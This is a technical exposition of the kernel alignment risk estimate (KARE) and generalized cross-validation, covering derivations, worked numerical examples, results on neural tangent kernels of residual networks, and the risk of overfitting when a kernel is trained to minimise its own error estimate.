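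$$\text{KARE} = \frac{\frac1N\, y^\top\big(\frac1N K+\lambda I\big)^{-2}y}{\Big(\frac1N\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\frac1N K+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\Big)^2}.$$

This is the same quantity as generalized cross-validation (GCV), which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978. GCV divides the training error by the square of the average fraction that ridge regression leaves unfitted along the kernel's eigenvectors. With $G = K/N+\lambda I$, two lines show that they are equal:

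$$\text{training error} = \tfrac1N\|\lambda G^{-1}y\|^2 = \lambda^2\cdot\tfrac1N\,y^\top G^{-2}y,$$

$$\text{GCV} = \frac{\lambda^2\cdot\frac1N\,y^\top G^{-2}y}{\big(\frac1N\mathrm{Tr}\,\lambda G^{-1}\big)^2} = \text{KARE}.$$

Suppose there are two training examples, $K/N$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, $\lambda = 0.1$, and the label vector has squared length 2. The denominator of KARE is $\big(\frac12(\frac1{1.1}+\frac1{0.2})\big)^2 \approx 8.73$. If the label vector lies along the first eigenvector, the numerator is $1/1.1^2 \approx 0.83$ and the estimated test error is about 0.095. If it lies along the second, the numerator is $1/0.2^2 = 25$ and the estimate is about 2.86. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1, which is lower than the kernel's estimated error in the second case.

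Leaving out one example at a time shows where the 2.86 comes from. Suppose both examples have the same similarity to themselves, so that

$$\frac1N K = \begin{pmatrix}0.55 & 0.45\\ 0.45 & 0.55\end{pmatrix}.$$

Labels along the first eigenvector are then $(1,1)$, and labels along the second are $(1,-1)$. A model fitted only to the second example, with the same ridge term, makes a prediction for the first example that is $0.45/0.65 \approx 0.69$ times the second example's label. The squared error is therefore $(1-0.69)^2 \approx 0.095$ when the labels agree and $(1+0.69)^2 \approx 2.86$ when they differ. In general, the leave-one-out error on example $i$, before squaring, is $(G^{-1}y)_i/(G^{-1})_{ii}$, and GCV replaces each $(G^{-1})_{ii}$ with the average of the diagonal entries of $G^{-1}$.

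Jacot and colleagues derive the estimator another way. Ridge regression on a finite sample with penalty $\lambda$ behaves on average like ridge regression on unlimited data with a larger penalty $\vartheta$, so it learns a fraction $d/(d+\vartheta)$ of a component with eigenvalue $d$. The test error is then about $(\vartheta/\lambda)^2$ times the training error, and one can estimate $\vartheta$ as $1/(\frac1N\mathrm{Tr}\,G^{-1})$. In the example, $\vartheta$ is about 0.34, so the estimated test error is 11.5 times the training error.

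The derivation treats the data as Gaussian, and its error bounds weaken as the ridge shrinks. KARE still closely tracked the true error with standard kernels on 2,000 MNIST 7s and 9s and on 1,000 particle-physics events. On 200 digits, both KARE and four-fold cross-validation found the kernel width and ridge that minimized the test error.

### The kernels of real residual networks

Those were textbook kernels with one or two adjustable settings. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) applied GCV to empirical NTKs of residual networks with 18 to 101 layers, some with random weights and some pretrained on ImageNet. They gave the pretrained networks new random output layers and computed the kernel from a single output to save time. The table covers the pretrained networks. Its errors are percentages of test images misclassified, and its exponents describe how fast the squared test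 error of well-tuned ridge regression falls with more data.

| Data and network | Last-layer features, error | Kernel, error | Fine-tuned network, error | True exponent | Exponent from GCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 0.162 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7 | 21.3 | 15.3 | 0.099 | 0.085 |
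| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 5.6 | – | – |

Over many training set sizes and ridge strengths, more than 90% of GCV's estimates were within 0.09 of the true squared error, in both absolute and relative terms. The correlation between estimated and true error was at least 0.979 on every dataset, including Fashion-MNIST, where the kernel came from a random ResNet-18. GCV was least accurate when the ridge was very small.

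The usual bounds based on a function's kernel norm did much worse. The norm of the fitted function, divided by $\sqrt N$, grew with more data while the test error fell, so the bound predicts the wrong trend. Wei and colleagues conclude that the true labelling function has an effectively infinite norm. This seems to conflict with Marreddy and Liu's finding that squared label components shrink as the square of the eigenvalue, which would keep the norm small. On CIFAR-10, the decay rates that Wei and colleagues fitted imply that the squared components shrink only as about the 0.7th power of the eigenvalue for a random ResNet-18, and the 0.9th power for a pretrained one. Marreddy and Liu used batches of 100 images, so they may have measured only the start of a long tail.

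Pretraining raised the true exponent from 0.059 to 0.162 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.014 to 0.124 on CIFAR-100. A kernel fixed after training can therefore gain more from extra data than one fixed before training. Vyas and colleagues found the opposite for their frozen kernels, but those came from networks that had already trained on thousands of labels for the same task, and their exponents described classification error.

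Pretraining helped because the labels were much better aligned with the leading eigenvectors of the pretrained kernels than with those of the random ones. This more than made up for the slower decay of the pretrained kernels' eigenvalues, which on its own would make learning harder. By contrast, when VGG19 trained on its own task, Baratin and colleagues saw the kernel concentrate in fewer directions.

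Wei and colleagues prove that GCV approaches the true error if the kernel's features obey a standard law for large random matrices. They can't check that law directly on image data, but they verify some of its consequences. Their result applies only to ridge regression. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that GCV is generally wrong, even with unlimited data, for a linear model trained by gradient descent and stopped early. So one can't simply apply the same correction to a linearized network that has trained for a fixed number of epochs.

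### Choosing weights for their kernel

Jacot and colleagues suggested minimizing KARE over kernels, for instance to choose a ridge and a length scale. NTK-KARE, a method from 2025, goes much further and treats every weight of a neural network as a setting of its kernel. One step of such training looks like this:

1. Compute the gradients of the network's output on the training examples at the current weights $\theta$, and from them the kernel matrix $K_\theta$.
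2. Compute KARE from $K_\theta$, the training labels and the ridge.
3. Move $\theta$ in a direction that lowers KARE.

The final predictor is ridge regression with $K_\theta$, which doesn't use the network's own output. The third step needs second derivatives of the network because the kernel is built from first derivatives. An exact calculation also has to invert an $N\times N$ matrix every time, so each training step takes far more computation than a step of ordinary training.

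The two-input network $f(x) = a_1w_1x_1 + a_2w_2x_2$ shows what the objective rewards. On the four points $(\pm1,\pm1)$ with label $x_1$, its kernel has $k_i = a_i^2+w_i^2$ and

$$\text{KARE} = \left(\frac{4}{1+\frac{k_1+\lambda}{k_2+\lambda}+\frac{2(k_1+\lambda)}{\lambda}}\right)^2.$$

KARE falls when $k_1$ grows or $k_2$ shrinks. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the second pair of weights at 0.1, KARE is 0.83 when the first pair is also at 0.1, 0.20 when it is at 0.3, and 0.016 when it is at 0.7.

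Experiments with NTK-KARE on simulated and real datasets compared three predictors: an ordinarily trained network, ridge regression with that network's final kernel, and ridge regression with the KARE-trained kernel. The first two performed about equally well, in line with earlier work on final kernels. The KARE-trained kernel consistently generalized better than both.

### When the labels have shaped the kernel

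The argument for KARE as an estimate assumes that the kernel doesn't depend on the training labels. Wei and colleagues met this condition because their kernels came from networks with random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet. NTK-KARE violates it from the first step, because it trains the kernel to lower the estimate computed from those labels.

The estimate can be far off when a kernel has memorized its labels. Suppose that the labels are $\pm1$ and that $K/N$ on the training examples is $yy^\top/N$ plus a small multiple of the identity. If that multiple and the ridge $\lambda$ add up to 0.1, then $K/N+\lambda I$ has eigenvalue 1.1 along $y$ and 0.1 in all orthogonal directions. With many examples, KARE is then about $(0.1/1.1)^2 \approx 0.008$.

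At a new input, the prediction is $g(x)/1.1$, where $g$ is the feature that equals $y$ on the training examples. If $g$ is a useful pattern, the kernel may predict well. If $g$ is a memorized list that gives random signs elsewhere, the expected squared error is $1+1/1.1^2 \approx 1.83$. KARE is 0.008 in both cases. Leave-one-out cross-validation would also be misleading, because it refits the model without the held-out example but keeps a kernel that was learned using that example's label. Computing KARE on fresh labelled examples would reveal the memorization, because $g$ would no longer match the labels.

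The same failure occurs with far fewer adjustable settings. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each and tuned a kernel on each one to minimize a cross-validation estimate of its error. The estimate fell throughout tuning, but the true test error, on average, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose.

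They also compared two kernels on 13 standard benchmarks. One uses a single length scale for all the input features. The other uses a separate length scale for each feature, so it includes the first as a special case. They chose the settings by minimizing the sum of squared leave-one-out errors, which is closely related to GCV. Each pair in this table lists the single-scale kernel first.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Leave-one-out sum | Test error (%) |
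|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 170 | 13 | 42.6 / 37.0 | 16.7 / 22.8 |
| german | 700 | 20 | 228.3 / 221.7 | 23.5 / 25.8 |
| image | 1,300 | 18 | 74.1 / 44.5 | 3.0 / 2.2 |

On the heart dataset, the more flexible kernel had a better estimated test error but a much worse actual one. It was significantly more accurate only on the image dataset, which has the most training examples of the 13.

A neural network's kernel has thousands or millions of adjustable weights instead of 20. This doesn't necessarily make it overfit, since networks with more weights than training examples often generalize well when trained on the ordinary loss. The closest parallel is deep kernel learning, in which a network transforms the inputs and a standard kernel compares the results. The network's weights are usually trained to maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability that the kernel's statistical model assigns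 to the training labels. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found that this can overfit more than training the same network on the squared loss. In one experiment, they trained a pretrained network further to predict people's ages from photographs. Doubling the batch size to 200 improved the training criterion but lowered the average log probability of the test labels from −4.7 to −10.4.

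Ober and colleagues blame a term in the marginal likelihood that rewards making all the training examples similar to one another. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, reply that another term, which depends on how well the kernel fits the labels, counteracts this. They point out that if the original argument were right, even simple kernels would end up making almost straight-line predictions, but these kernels don't. They accept that the marginal likelihood can be misaligned with generalization. Unlike the marginal likelihood, KARE estimates the test error directly, but this is an advantage only while the estimate remains valid.

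Theory offers little reassurance about NTK-KARE, which takes many steps and reuses the labels in every one. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) analyses a network after a single gradient step and then fits ridge regression on fresh data, because reusing the same data "significantly complicates the analysis". *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023) splits its data in the same way.

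*Preventing Over-Fitting during Model Selection via Bayesian Regularisation of the Hyper-Parameters* (Cawley and Talbot, 2007) reduces overfitting of the selection criterion by adding a penalty on the kernel's settings, which improved results on the same kind of benchmark. Another safeguard is to stop the optimization early, using separate validation data. The best evidence that NTK-KARE avoids this overfitting is its performance on test data, since a low final value of KARE on the training labels would be no evidence. NTK-KARE could perform well on test data even if its estimate of the test error were far too low, as long as lowering the estimate still led to better kernels.

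### A good kernel from a network that is wrong

If the test results hold more widely, they show that a good kernel can be learned directly, and that ordinary training doesn't find the best kernel an architecture can provide. They aren't evidence that ordinary training works by lowering its kernel's test error. Training the kernel directly and training the network normally can even push the same weights in opposite directions.

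Suppose the first pair in the two-input network starts at $a_1 = 0.1$ and $w_1 = -0.1$, with the second pair at 0.1 as before. KARE depends only on the squares of the weights, so lowering it increases the magnitudes of $a_1$ and $w_1$ but keeps their signs. At 0.7 and −0.7, the kernel is as good as it was with two positive weights, but the network outputs roughly $-0.49x_1$, which has the wrong sign at all four points. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss has to correct that sign, so it first shrinks both weights toward zero. Meanwhile, the second pair hardly moves, so the irrelevant input comes to contribute more to the kernel than the relevant one.
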